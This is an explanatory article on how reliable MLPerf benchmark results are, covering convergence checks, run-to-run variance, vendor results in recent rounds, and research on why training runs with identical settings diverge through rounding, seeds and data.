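MLCommons scores Llama 3.1 405B on only three runs, and drops the fastest and slowest. MLCommons says that this benchmark needed at least 256 GPUs per submission when it was introduced, and its runs are fairly consistent. If results are normally distributed, the middle of three runs would have a standard deviation of about 2%. For the LoRA benchmark, which uses ten runs, the score's standard deviation is about 3%, and it would be 6% or 7% with only three.

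### The reference convergence check

If an entry reaches its target after much less training than the reference needs, the submitter may have had lucky seeds or found better hyperparameters. The code may also depart from the reference in a way the Closed division forbids. A reviewer could easily miss such a change in thousands of lines of code, but if it makes the model learn faster, it will show up in the number of training samples.

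MLPerf compares that number with a reference convergence point, or RCP, which records how much training the reference needs at a given batch size. Kanter, speaking for MLCommons in 2021, listed RCPs among the improvements to the benchmark. A benchmark's owners create RCPs by running the reference at three or more batch sizes, and MLCommons suggests a small one, a very large one and one in between. They use at least twice as many seeds as a submitter has to run, which makes the reference result less likely to be skewed by luck. They also record the numeric precision.

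Issue 838 on MLCommons' training repository, *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, shows how the check works. In October 2025, psyhtest posted the checker's output there for an entry with a batch size of 32. Of the 20 reference runs, three reached the target after 196,608 samples, eight after 208,896, five after 221,184 and four after 233,472. The mean was 215,040 samples and the standard deviation was 11,977.

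The checker allowed a maximum speed-up of 1.042, which set the minimum at 206,333 samples, the reference mean divided by 1.042. The submission failed because it averaged 180,576 samples, 16% below the reference mean and far below the minimum.

The issue doesn't explain where 1.042 comes from, but the numbers match a one-sided t-test at the 5% level, to the nearest sample. A t-test estimates how big a difference between two averages chance alone could plausibly produce. A submitter has to run this benchmark ten times. Without the fastest and slowest runs, that leaves 8 from the submitter and 18 from the reference, and

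floor = mean − t × s × √(1/18 + 1/8)

= 215,040 − 1.711 × 11,977 × 0.4249

= 206,333

Here s is the standard deviation of all twenty reference runs. The value 1.711 is the 95th percentile of the t-distribution with 18 + 8 − 2 = 24 degrees of freedom. The maximum speed-up is then 215,040 / 206,333, or 1.042.

If this is the right formula, an entry that learns exactly like the reference will still fail about one time in twenty. The formula also sets the floor further below the mean for noisier benchmarks. The floor is 4% below the mean for Llama 3.1 8B at this batch size. With the same numbers of runs, it would be about 7% below for the LoRA benchmark at a batch size of 8.

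An entry that lands between the floor and the mean passes, but MLCommons adjusts its result. When a result needed fewer epochs than the reference with the same hyperparameters, the adjustment makes it reflect the expected number. If psyhtest's entry had averaged 210,000 samples, MLCommons would have multiplied its time by 215,040 / 210,000, or 1.024. This removes most of the benefit of lucky seeds. MLCommons doesn't mention a matching adjustment for unlucky seeds.

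psyhtest lists two ways to deal with the failure. One was to make the model learn more slowly, by using more warm-up samples (up to about 16,000, as in the reference) and changing the learning rate. The other was for Nvidia to submit new RCPs within days.

Making training worse on purpose helps the Closed division compare machines, because the comparison works best if every machine does the same amount of training. An entry that needs 16% fewer samples would look roughly 16% faster even if its chips were no better than those in other entries.

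The case for new RCPs is stronger if the reference had poor settings, and some evidence suggests it did. MLCommons' version 5.1 figures are 161,587 samples at a batch size of 16 and 226,714 at 64. Linear interpolation between them gives about 183,000 at a batch size of 32. The failed entry, at 180,576, is very close to that, while the reference mean of 215,040 is well above it. The checker should discard a reference point that far above the line between its neighbours, so the neighbouring figures may have been added after psyhtest ran the checker. The submission was probably learning at a normal rate and the reference was slow.

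### Accuracy and precision in MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. Random variation in training therefore doesn't affect the result, but a submitter can gain speed by making the model less accurate. The usual method is quantization, which stores the model's weights as less precise numbers, such as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so that the chip moves less data and does simpler arithmetic.

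The Closed division allows lower-precision number formats if the model stays above an accuracy floor. In the 2024 rules, some benchmark names end in "-99" or "-99.9", and entries must keep at least that percentage of the target accuracy. With a target of 80%, a "-99" entry needs 79.2% and a "-99.9" entry needs 79.92%. BERT, a recommendation model and 3D U-Net came in both versions. An 8-bit model might meet the lower floor but not the higher one, so the same chip can need a slower format, and get a worse time, on the "-99.9" version.

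Quantization usually involves calibration, which means running sample data through the model to choose the range of values the integers should cover. Submitters must describe their calibration in writing a week before the submission deadline and include the code in their entry. They must also provide logs from a separate accuracy run. Retraining could recover some of the accuracy lost to quantization, but MLCommons allows it only in the Open division. Dell notes that in version 2.1 the accuracy limits don't apply to that division.

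A standard program, the load generator, produces the test requests, and the organisers send out its random seeds a week before the deadline. An entry needs only one performance run for each scenario, such as processing a large batch offline or answering requests as they arrive at a server. Accuracy above the floor doesn't improve an entry's rank, so in the "-99" version of the example, a slightly faster model that scores 79.3% ranks ahead of one that scores 80%.

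## What does an MLPerf result still leave open?

The results table in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* lists one time per benchmark and omits the margin that remains after averaging, which is roughly ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for all others.

In version 6.0, the round that MLCommons published in June 2026, the gap between two rival chips was about as big as that margin. These are the times in minutes for systems with eight chips, from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026), a trade-press copy of the results:

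| Chip | Llama 2 70B LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 5.61 | 63.5 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 7.86 | 82.2 |
| AMD MI355X | 8.27 | 86.8 |
| AMD MI350X | 10.09 | 109.0 |

(Wccftech labels the B200 row "GB200", the name of a related product. But the gaps match AMD's own comparison with the B200, and another of Wccftech's "GB200" times is identical to one that the cloud company CoreWeave reports for B200 chips.)

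The MI355X took 5.3% longer than the B200 on the first benchmark and 5.6% longer on the second. AMD (2026) calls this competitive, and the margins support that. If chance can shift a time by 5% either way, the B200's range on the first benchmark is 7.46 to 8.25 minutes and the MI355X's is 7.86 to 8.68. These ranges overlap, so AMD could come out ahead if both companies repeated their entries. But NVIDIA led on both benchmarks, which is better evidence of a small real lead than either gap alone. The GB300's lead is much clearer, because the MI355X took 47% longer on one benchmark and 37% longer on the other, far more than luck could explain.

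Ten partners also entered systems with AMD chips, and AMD reports that their times on these two benchmarks were within 6% of its own. Systems with the same chip could therefore differ by about as much as AMD's and NVIDIA's do.

Version 6.1, published on 16 November 2026, has larger gaps, at least among NVIDIA's own products. NVIDIA (2026) compares its new Vera Rubin system with the GB300 at equal chip counts on seven benchmarks. Vera Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, and 1.4 times as fast on the two benchmarks where it gained least. Even 1.4 is far outside MLCommons' margins. Google (2026) published ten results in the same round, some on its own Ironwood chips and some on NVIDIA's. Where both kinds of chip ran the same benchmark, readers can compare two vendors' chips using results from a single submitter.

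In MLPerf Inference, which of two chips ranks higher can depend on the scenario. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports AMD's figures from the April 2026 round for one model, Llama 2 70B. AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 when processing a large batch offline, and reached 97% of its speed in the server test and 119% in the interactive test. The 3% deficit means very little, because each figure may rest on a single run. The 19% lead is probably meaningful, but only for people who need quick replies.

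### The number of chips

Time to train measures a whole system, so a large lead can come mostly from the number of chips. Wccftech lists 4.46 minutes for NVIDIA on Llama 3.1 8B and 58.63 minutes for the "nearest alternative", about 13 times as long. The NVIDIA system had 1,024 chips, while the alternative had 16 of AMD's MI350X. Among 16-chip systems, the MI350X took 76% longer than NVIDIA's GB300 and 20% longer than NVIDIA's older generation.

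The best time can get worse between rounds. According to NVIDIA, the fastest entry for FLUX.1, an image generator, took 12.5 minutes on 1,152 chips in version 5.1. In version 6.0 the best time rose to 17.1 minutes because nobody entered a system that large again. The fastest entry that round used 512 chips, so its total chip time was about 40% lower. In version 6.1, the fastest DeepSeek-V3 time came from 10,240 of the older GB300 chips, not from Vera Rubin.

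Dividing performance by the number of chips doesn't fully correct for system size, because larger systems spend more time exchanging data and their larger batches usually require more training. In its statement for MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), CoreWeave reports training DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. It calls this near-linear scaling, although four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports much better scaling for Vera Rubin at smaller system sizes, where going from 256 to 1,024 chips cut training time from 16 minutes to about four. A buyer who wants 8,000 chips can't safely extrapolate from either result.

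The number of chips can't fully explain one set of training times from version 6.0. The systems that Wccftech labels GB200 took 49.0 minutes to train Llama 3.1 8B with 16 chips, 39.0 with 32 and 16.5 with 64. Doubling the hardware should at best halve the time, but going from 32 to 64 chips made training 2.4 times as fast. A smooth curve through the 16-chip and 64-chip times would put the 32-chip time at about 28 minutes. The 32-chip system probably had a slower network, weaker software or less tuning than the others, but a reader can't tell which from the time alone.

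### Chip, software and recipe

Roughly speaking,

time to train = samples needed to reach the target / samples processed per second

An MLPerf time combines the effects of the chip, the code and the training recipe. A better chip, or better code on the same chip, processes more samples per second. Changes to the training recipe, such as a new learning-rate schedule, mostly reduce the number of samples needed.

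Mattson and colleagues compared the best 16-chip results from the first two rounds, versions 0.5 and 0.6, and found that training became 1.3 times as fast on average with unchanged hardware. These gains have continued, though unevenly. On 512 Blackwell Ultra chips, NVIDIA's best time for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 5.2 minutes in version 5.1 to 4.64 minutes in version 6.0, while its time for the LoRA benchmark stayed at 0.40 minutes.

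Some recent gains come almost entirely from software. NVIDIA reports that the speed of each GB300 chip training DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 trillion to 1,648 trillion calculations per second in three months, an improvement of 27%. This is NVIDIA's own measurement, not an MLPerf entry. It covers only calculation speed, so none of the gain can come from a training recipe that needs fewer samples. But the engineers also moved part of the model from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, so the new software doesn't do exactly the same calculations as the old.

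NVIDIA credits two software changes with a 93% speed-up on the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. One merges small operations into larger ones, and the other records a whole training step so that the chip can replay it without waiting for instructions from the main processor.

A single software routine can greatly affect an MLPerf result. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes that made FLUX.1 train faster on AMD chips. Rewriting one routine, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, increased training speed by 28%. Four smaller changes added between 0.5% and 5.3% each, and if all the gains multiply, the total is about 45%. Anyone who judged the chip by AMD's training time before these changes would have badly underestimated it.

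Software matters at least as much in MLPerf Inference. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA's systems ran DeepSeek-R1 2.7 times as fast in April 2026 as six months earlier, on the same hardware. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports further software gains of up to 1.6 times by September.

AMD's improvement between versions 5.1 and 6.0 is harder to classify. The same chips became 11% to 19% faster on the two language benchmarks over seven months. Arunachalam and colleagues credit faster code and a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. In the 4-bit format, each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor. Before rounding, the software mixes the numbers in each block so that one extreme value distorts the others less.

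Training in 4 bits was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, but on the LoRA benchmark, a model trained only in 4 bits never reached the quality target. AMD's engineers therefore keep an 8-bit copy of the weights in CPU memory, train in 4 bits for most of the run, and then switch to the copy and finish in 8 bits to recover the lost accuracy. The Closed division permits this. But the right moment to switch presumably depends on the model and the target, so a customer with a different model may not get the same speed-up.

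It is also unclear how much time 4-bit arithmetic saved. Vultr, one of AMD's partners, says it used an 8-bit recipe on the same MI355X chip. If that is accurate, and Vultr's times were within 6% of AMD's, 4-bit arithmetic may have saved less time than AMD suggests.

Recipe changes can have much larger effects than any of this. In 2022 MosaicML, a company that sold training software, reported that one ResNet-50 recipe took 110.5 minutes and another took 23.8 minutes on the same eight NVIDIA A100 chips. NVIDIA's own Closed entry on eight A100s took 28.7 minutes. From the times alone, a reader might conclude that MosaicML's hardware was nearly four times slower than NVIDIA's, or slightly faster, depending on which MosaicML result they saw.

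HPE, a server manufacturer, found an even larger effect in version 6.0. Training Llama 3.1 405B on one rack of GB300 chips took 475 minutes. Cutting the warm-up to 150 steps reduced the time to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size brought it down to 50 minutes. HPE entered both faster results in the Open division.

Hong's log from the previous year may explain why the shorter warm-up helped so much. With 9,143 warm-up steps and only about 272 steps of training, a learning rate that rises linearly would reach only about 3% of its maximum. HPE's starting point may have had the same problem. In the Closed division, the reference convergence check limits how much an entry can gain from faster convergence, so the chips are compared on more equal terms, but all of them may be running a poor training recipe. The results are still fine for ranking chips, but much less useful for estimating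 how long a well-run training job would take.

MLCommons doesn't regard software differences as a flaw. Working-group co-chair Pavan Yalamanchili argues in the announcement of the version 6.0 results (MLCommons, 2026) that the accuracy threshold helps people see how hardware and implementation choices affect performance. Measuring hardware and software together makes sense for a customer who will use the vendor's software anyway. But it is a mistake to read the result as a property of the chip, or to expect the same speed on a model that the vendor's engineers haven't spent months optimising.

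The measured time also excludes some preparation. AMD's software runs a short warm-up on artificial data to compile its routines, then resets the model before the measured run begins. The fastest LoRA entry in version 6.0 trained for only 24 seconds, so preparation could easily take longer than training. This hardly matters for a job that lasts weeks, but it matters to someone who runs many short jobs.

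### Checking an entry from outside

How much an outsider can check depends partly on the entry's availability category. An "Available" system contains only parts that people can buy or rent. A "Preview" system has to qualify as Available in the next round, and the "Research, Development, or Internal" category covers experimental or in-house equipment. Submitters in the last two categories may keep their code private, so outsiders can check the least about the newest hardware. In every category, outsiders can't see the committee's review or its waivers.

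Even with all the code, a rerun needs the right machine. Ten runs of Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200 chips would take about 14 hours, or 110 chip-hours, which a university group could probably afford. A single DeepSeek-V3 run on 8,192 GB300 chips uses only about 276 chip-hours, but the checker needs access to all 8,192 chips at once. A run on 256 chips would use about 143 chip-hours, but it wouldn't test the network or the large-batch settings that the 8,192-chip entry depends on.

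The software may also be closely tailored to one system. AMD's code loads prepared settings for every matrix shape used in training, and CoreWeave divided Llama 3.1 405B among its chips in a way that suits the GB300 rack. Someone with a different number of chips, or a different network between them, would have to redo some of that work.

KRAI, a British benchmarking company, had to do so in version 6.0. It took NVIDIA's version 5.0 code for the LoRA benchmark to Isambard AI, a national research computer in the UK. The computer didn't support the container tools that the code relied on, so KRAI rewrote that part and then tuned the program for speed. In runs with 16, 32 and 64 chips, Isambard's GH200s took 30% to 35% longer than the same number of H200s, which KRAI had tested with HPE. KRAI thinks power largely explains the difference, because the GH200s drew about 510 watts during training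 and the H200s about 700.

KRAI's result is good evidence that people outside NVIDIA can get its code to work. But KRAI changed both the code and the hardware, so the result doesn't show whether NVIDIA's original time was right.

AMD's partner results come closer to a replication. Several companies ran the benchmarks on their own machines and came within 6% of AMD's results, and The Decoder reports a margin of 4% for nine partners in MLPerf Inference. If AMD had relied on one exceptional machine, its partners would have struggled to match it. However, the partners sell or rent AMD systems, so they have a commercial interest in good results. They may also have had help that an ordinary customer wouldn't get. AMD's summary doesn't give the difference for each partner.

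Vendors provide instructions for repeating their entries, but these don't show that anyone has succeeded. To test properly whether an entry can be repeated, a group with no stake in the outcome would have to rent a matching system, run the submitted code unchanged, and publish all its times and any failed runs. TTA, a neutral Korean non-profit testing body, submitted its own entry, running Llama 3.1 8B on eight Blackwell cards with the reference software stack and the prescribed hyperparameters. This adds an independent measurement of a system but doesn't check any other entrant's result.

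### What readers can recover from the files

MLPerf's defenders can fairly answer much of this by pointing to the large public record behind each time. From the logs, a reader can work out how many samples each run needed and how many the system processed per second, and so tell whether an entry was faster because it learned from fewer samples or because it computed faster. The logs also show how much the runs of one entry differed, so the reader needn't rely on MLCommons' rough figure of 5%. The code should settle smaller questions, such as whether Vultr really trained in 8 bits.

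Readers can also use the public results to catch mistakes in companies' statements about them. ASUSTeK's statement for version 6.0 credits an eight-chip server with a result of 84.85 on "DeepSeek 671B". If that means minutes, the server used less than a tenth of the chip time that 256 GB300s needed, which isn't believable. The figure looks much more like a time for GPT-OSS 20B, which took the cloud company Lambda 96.46 minutes on eight B200s. ASUSTeK also wrongly describes its LoRA result as an "inference task". MLCommons publishes these statements without endorsing them, so readers should check any number against the results before using it.

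An MLPerf result covers only the runs that a company submitted, so it doesn't show how many weeks the engineers spent on the code or how many settings they tried beforehand. A reader also can't tell from one entry how much of the performance comes from the chip and how much from the software, even if the files are complete. That comparison requires several entries that run different software on the same chip, and MLPerf has those only when companies choose to submit them.

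### MLPerf Endpoints

MLPerf Endpoints, whose version 1.0 results appeared in November 2026, records more about the conditions of a test. It measures how well a system serves AI agents that write code or do office tasks, over the same kind of connection a customer's software would use. NVIDIA (2026) explains that, during the speed test, the benchmark checks the agent's requests to other software against reference values. A separate test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, checks that the model can still complete whole tasks.

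Each result includes several runs, apparently at different loads. NVIDIA's main comparison uses one run from each of two systems serving Kimi K3, a large open model. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Quantity | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
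| Wait for first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Status | Provisional | Verified |

NVIDIA advertises more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt, and these figures give a ratio of 11 per kilowatt and 28 per chip. But the 90th-percentile wait for a reply to start was twice as long on Vera Rubin. A reader given only one number for each system couldn't tell how much the advantage depends on the measure.

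The ratio also depends on which runs the companies made. NVIDIA required at least 50 tokens per second for each user, and the GB300 run was comfortably above that. A GB300 run under slightly heavier load might have produced more tokens in total and narrowed the gap, though surely by nowhere near a factor of ten.

In one respect, Endpoints gives readers less assurance than the older suites, because it publishes provisional results before peer review. When NVIDIA compared its GB300 and Vera Rubin results, MLCommons had verified only the GB300 result. NVIDIA's citation also gives a single value for each quantity at each load, with no spread across repeated runs. Endpoints shows much more clearly what kind of service a system provides, but readers still can't tell how much of the speed comes from the chip and how much from the software.

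## Why do two implementations of the same method give different results?

In MLPerf's Closed division, every program must be mathematically equivalent to the reference. Two companies can still train on the same data with the same settings and end up with different models, partly because their programs can round numbers differently.

In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The computer stores numbers in binary with a limited number of digits, so it rounds after every addition. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3, and the excess carries over into the total, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 happens to give exactly 0.5.

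That error is tiny, but neural networks use numbers with fewer bits than Python does. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. Chips usually keep running totals in 32 bits to avoid errors this large, but smaller errors remain.

One output of a network layer can be the sum of thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in its own pattern, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. The order can also change between two runs on one machine. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of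 atomic addition, in which many threads add to the same place in memory in no guaranteed order.

Software libraries can also do the same operation in several ways. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, version 7.6 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, had roughly ten algorithms for convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. Some turn the problem into a multiplication of large matrices, others use Fourier transforms, and some split the data into blocks in a way that depends on the hardware. Mathematically they all give the same answer, but they round differently. By default, frameworks time several of these algorithms on first use and keep the fastest. Timings fluctuate, so two runs on the same chip may use different algorithms. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee bit-for-bit reproducibility across chip architectures for any cuDNN routine, according to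 documentation cited in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026).

Most frameworks offer a deterministic mode, but Donaghy and colleagues point out that it only makes results repeatable on the same machine. Some hardware calculates a × b + c in one step and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also generate three different random sequences from the same seed, so a seed in a paper doesn't identify one set of starting weights unless the paper also names the hardware and software.

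### Different calculations under one name

Sometimes two frameworks really do calculate different things. The clearest case is momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. The gradient g measures how the error changes with each weight w, and momentum m is a running total of past gradients. Caffe, an early framework, uses

m ← αm + ηg, then w ← w − m

PyTorch and TensorFlow use

m ← αm + g, then w ← w − ηm

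Here η is the learning rate, and α sets how much of the old total survives each step. If the learning rate never changes, the two versions move the weights identically. But suppose that α is 0.9, the gradient is always 1, m starts at zero, and the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 after one step:

| Step | Caffe | PyTorch and TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (η = 0.1) | m = 0.1, so w moves by 0.10 | m = 1, so w moves by 0.10 |
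| 2 (η = 0.01) | m = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.10, so w moves by 0.10 | m = 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, so w moves by 0.019 |

Caffe's second step is about five times as large, because the old gradient is still multiplied by the old learning rate. In practice, the learning rate is usually cut after thousands of steps. With the same constant gradient, both versions would have reached a steady step of 1.0 by then, and the first step after the cut would be 0.91 in Caffe and 0.10 in the others. Caffe's step would take about forty more steps to shrink to about 0.10.

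Mattson and colleagues say the difference is tiny in many cases but can hinder training with large batches. That seems plausible, because such training often starts with a warm-up, when the learning rate rises and Caffe's steps would lag behind it.

PyTorch and TensorFlow also differ in how they handle uneven padding, the extra values that a network adds around the edge of an image, which makes it harder to move trained weights between them. Frameworks can also apply image augmentations, the random changes that add variety to the training photographs, in different orders. The order matters because rotating a photograph after cropping it leaves blank corners, while cropping out the middle after rotating usually removes them.

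Li and colleagues list many similar choices in preparing the test images, besides the colour order. When decoding a JPEG file, one popular image library multiplies a colour value by 1.402 where another uses 1.403. Even for the strongest red, this changes the result by only about an eighth of a brightness level out of 255, so it matters only when it makes the value round to a different number. Cropping and resizing cause larger differences. The usual recipe for Inception-v3 keeps the central 87.5% of each photograph and shrinks it to 299 by 299 pixels. In tests that again used only example photographs, Li and colleagues found that the network's predictions changed when they skipped the crop, used a different resizing method, or changed the order of two rescaling steps.

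Implementations of the same method may even use different networks. Mattson and colleagues found several slightly different versions of ResNet-50 in the frameworks' code collections, and these differences made it impossible to compare older claims about training speed. MLPerf therefore specifies a version called v1.5, which sets three details of the design. If each detail has two options, eight different networks could be called ResNet-50.

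One of the three is which filter halves the image's resolution. A filter one pixel wide that moves two pixels at a time skips three quarters of the positions in the image, while the three-pixel filter in v1.5 covers them all.

Differences like these can shift the score in the same direction on every run, so they are part of the implementation effect. Controlled experiments on image networks between 2020 and 2022 showed that rounding behaves much more like a change of seed.

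### Identical runs with different results

Pham and colleagues trained six image classifiers 16 times each under many combinations of library versions, always on the same machine and with the same type of GPU. They let the random seeds vary in half of the main experiments and fixed every seed in the other half, so that those runs had the same starting weights, order of examples and augmentations. The study took 2,304 training runs and 4,838 hours of GPU time.

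The table gives the largest gap they found between the best and worst of 16 runs, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Network | Task | Seeds vary | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | Handwritten digits | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | Handwritten digits | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | Handwritten digits | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | Photographs, 10 classes | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | Photographs, 10 classes | 2.1 | 1.9 |
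| WideResNet-28-10 | Photographs, 100 classes | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The LeNets are very small, and some random starting weights make their training fail. Four of the 16 LeNet5 runs ended below 20% accuracy. Fixing the seeds prevented these failures. For the three larger networks, it made no statistically detectable difference to the spread in accuracy, even though only the order of arithmetic and the choice of algorithm could still vary. WideResNet's accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% with the library combination that had the largest gap, and the smallest gap for any combination was 1.6 points.

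A gap of that size can reverse a comparison. With fixed seeds, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%, but the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a researcher who trained each network once would wrongly rank ResNet38 above ResNet56 about one time in nine. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners and found that 84% were unaware of such variation or unsure whether it existed.

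Training time varied even more, though much of that came from how the team measured it. With fixed seeds, ResNet56 took between 2,986 and 7,324 seconds to reach its best validation accuracy, so the slowest run took 145% longer than the fastest. When the team measured time to the lowest validation loss, a more gradual measure of error, the gap fell to 16%. Accuracy hardly changes late in training, so chance can easily determine which epoch has the highest accuracy. MLPerf avoids the flat part of the accuracy curve for the same reason.

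### Stable averages, changing predictions

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of randomness more cleanly in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022) and repeated the experiment on several kinds of chip. They trained some networks with varying seeds and deterministic software, some with fixed seeds and ordinary software, and some with both sources of randomness. They kept the hyperparameters and library versions the same throughout.

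For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy varied little between training runs. Its standard deviation was 0.10 percentage points with varying seeds and 0.05 with fixed seeds and ordinary software. But two networks that differed only because of rounding gave different answers for 14.7% of the test photographs, almost as many as the 14.9% for networks with different seeds, and therefore different starting weights.

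Average accuracy can stay so steady because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Suppose a fraction d of the n test images switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, independently and equally often in each direction. Then

standard deviation of accuracy between runs = √(d / 2n)

With d = 0.147 and ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, this comes to 0.12 points. The measured values are slightly lower, partly because some changes only replace one wrong answer with another.

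The formula also helps explain why Pham and colleagues found such large gaps. They tested on only 2,500 images, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.54 points if d is the same. They measured about 0.7 for WideResNet, and the gap between the best and worst of 16 runs is typically three or four standard deviations. The two studies therefore agree much more closely than their headline numbers do. Rounding changes many individual answers, and how far the score moves depends largely on the size of the test set.

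Accuracy varies more between runs on small parts of a test set than on the whole. In Pham and colleagues' study, WideResNet recognised between 8 and 19 of the 21 camels, depending on the run. Zhuang and colleagues found that, with 100 classes, accuracy on the most variable class varied 23 times as much as overall accuracy. Chance alone would make it vary about ten times as much, since each class has only a hundredth of the images.

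In a dataset of celebrity portraits, only 1,387 of the 24,267 positive examples were men, and the share of positives that the network missed varied 4.6 times as much for men as it did overall. A stable overall score therefore doesn't guarantee stable results for a small group.

(Finished language models show a similar pattern. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports that changing the GPU or batch size used to run a model altered individual answers but hardly affected total accuracy.)

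The type of GPU made no clear difference to average accuracy. ResNet-18, a smaller network, averaged 73.37%, 73.30% and 73.42% on three NVIDIA chips, and runs on a single chip varied by more than these averages did. Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design, so their results didn't vary when the seeds were fixed.

The order of the data matters even on a TPU. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and shuffled them. The network adds up the gradients from the whole batch before each update, so shuffling should have no effect. The trained networks still differed, because shuffling changed the order of the additions.

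The network's design affected the variation in accuracy more than the chip did. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, cut the standard deviation of a small network's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points.

Removing the rounding noise can greatly increase GPU time. Deterministic software added 1% for one popular network and 85% for another on the same chip. In the worst case, a network with unusually large filters took about seven times as long on an older GPU.

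### How a rounding error grows

An error in the last digit of a number can change some of a trained network's predictions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) tested this by slightly changing one weight before training. After short training runs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions. Changes made earlier in training caused more disagreement. Each update depends on the current weights, so a small difference in the weights makes the next update slightly different, which adds to the difference.

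This growth has a limit. The same researchers varied the starting weights, the order of the data and the augmentations, first together and then one at a time. After a single epoch, varying any one of these produced 25% to 40% less variation than varying all three, but after full training it produced as much. This fits Pham and colleagues' result for the larger networks, where fixing the seeds did little to reduce the variation because rounding still made the runs diverge.

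The same thing seems to happen in language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small models, each with 300 million parameters, for each setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances had added, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but a laboratory can't work out the total variation by measuring each source of randomness separately and adding the variances.

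### Data, starting weights and tuning

Bouthillier and colleagues compared more of these sources on their five tasks, varying one at a time with 200 seeds for each. The largest source of variance was how the examples were split between the training and test sets. The starting weights and the order of the data each generally caused less than half as much variance.

Most of the variation from the data came from the limited size of the test set. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n test examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, that is 2.9 points with 250 examples and 0.46 points with 10,000. Leaderboard entries normally use the same test set, so some of this error cancels when two methods are compared. The error still matters when judging whether the higher-scoring method would also win on new data.

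To study tuning, the team ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of several search methods, allowing 200 trials per search. On average, the choice of hyperparameters caused about as much variance as the starting weights. This probably understates the differences between laboratories, because every search covered the same sensible range of settings with the same generous budget.

The study also leaves out most of the variation from hardware and software. Bouthillier and colleagues noticed that results changed with the GPU model and the PyTorch version, so they fixed both. Even then, they couldn't exactly repeat their results on image segmentation, one of the five tasks. They also proposed a rule for deciding when one method really beats another.

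None of these three studies had several teams write the same method independently. Pham and colleagues came closest by running their networks on three different core libraries, but the same higher-level library controlled all three. The spread between runs was similar in each core library. The experiments therefore measure the effects of rounding and seeds well, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of a different momentum formula or a misplaced crop.

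### Language models and current chips

These image networks are tiny by current standards. Repeating the experiments on the largest language models would cost far too much, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) gives as a reason for using cheaper measures of noise. But researchers have trained mid-sized models several times.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores varied widely across eight random seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The variation remained large when every run read the data in the same order. Scores were relatively stable on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage.

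Larger models may vary less, at least on average scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of the average benchmark score across three training seeds was 0.41 to 0.56 points for models with 1.34 billion parameters, and 0.03 to 0.09 points for models with 3.33 billion. But when the team randomly selected a different set of training documents for one of the larger models, the standard deviation was 0.45 points. Three seeds are too few to establish a trend, though the result again suggests that the data matters more than the starting weights.

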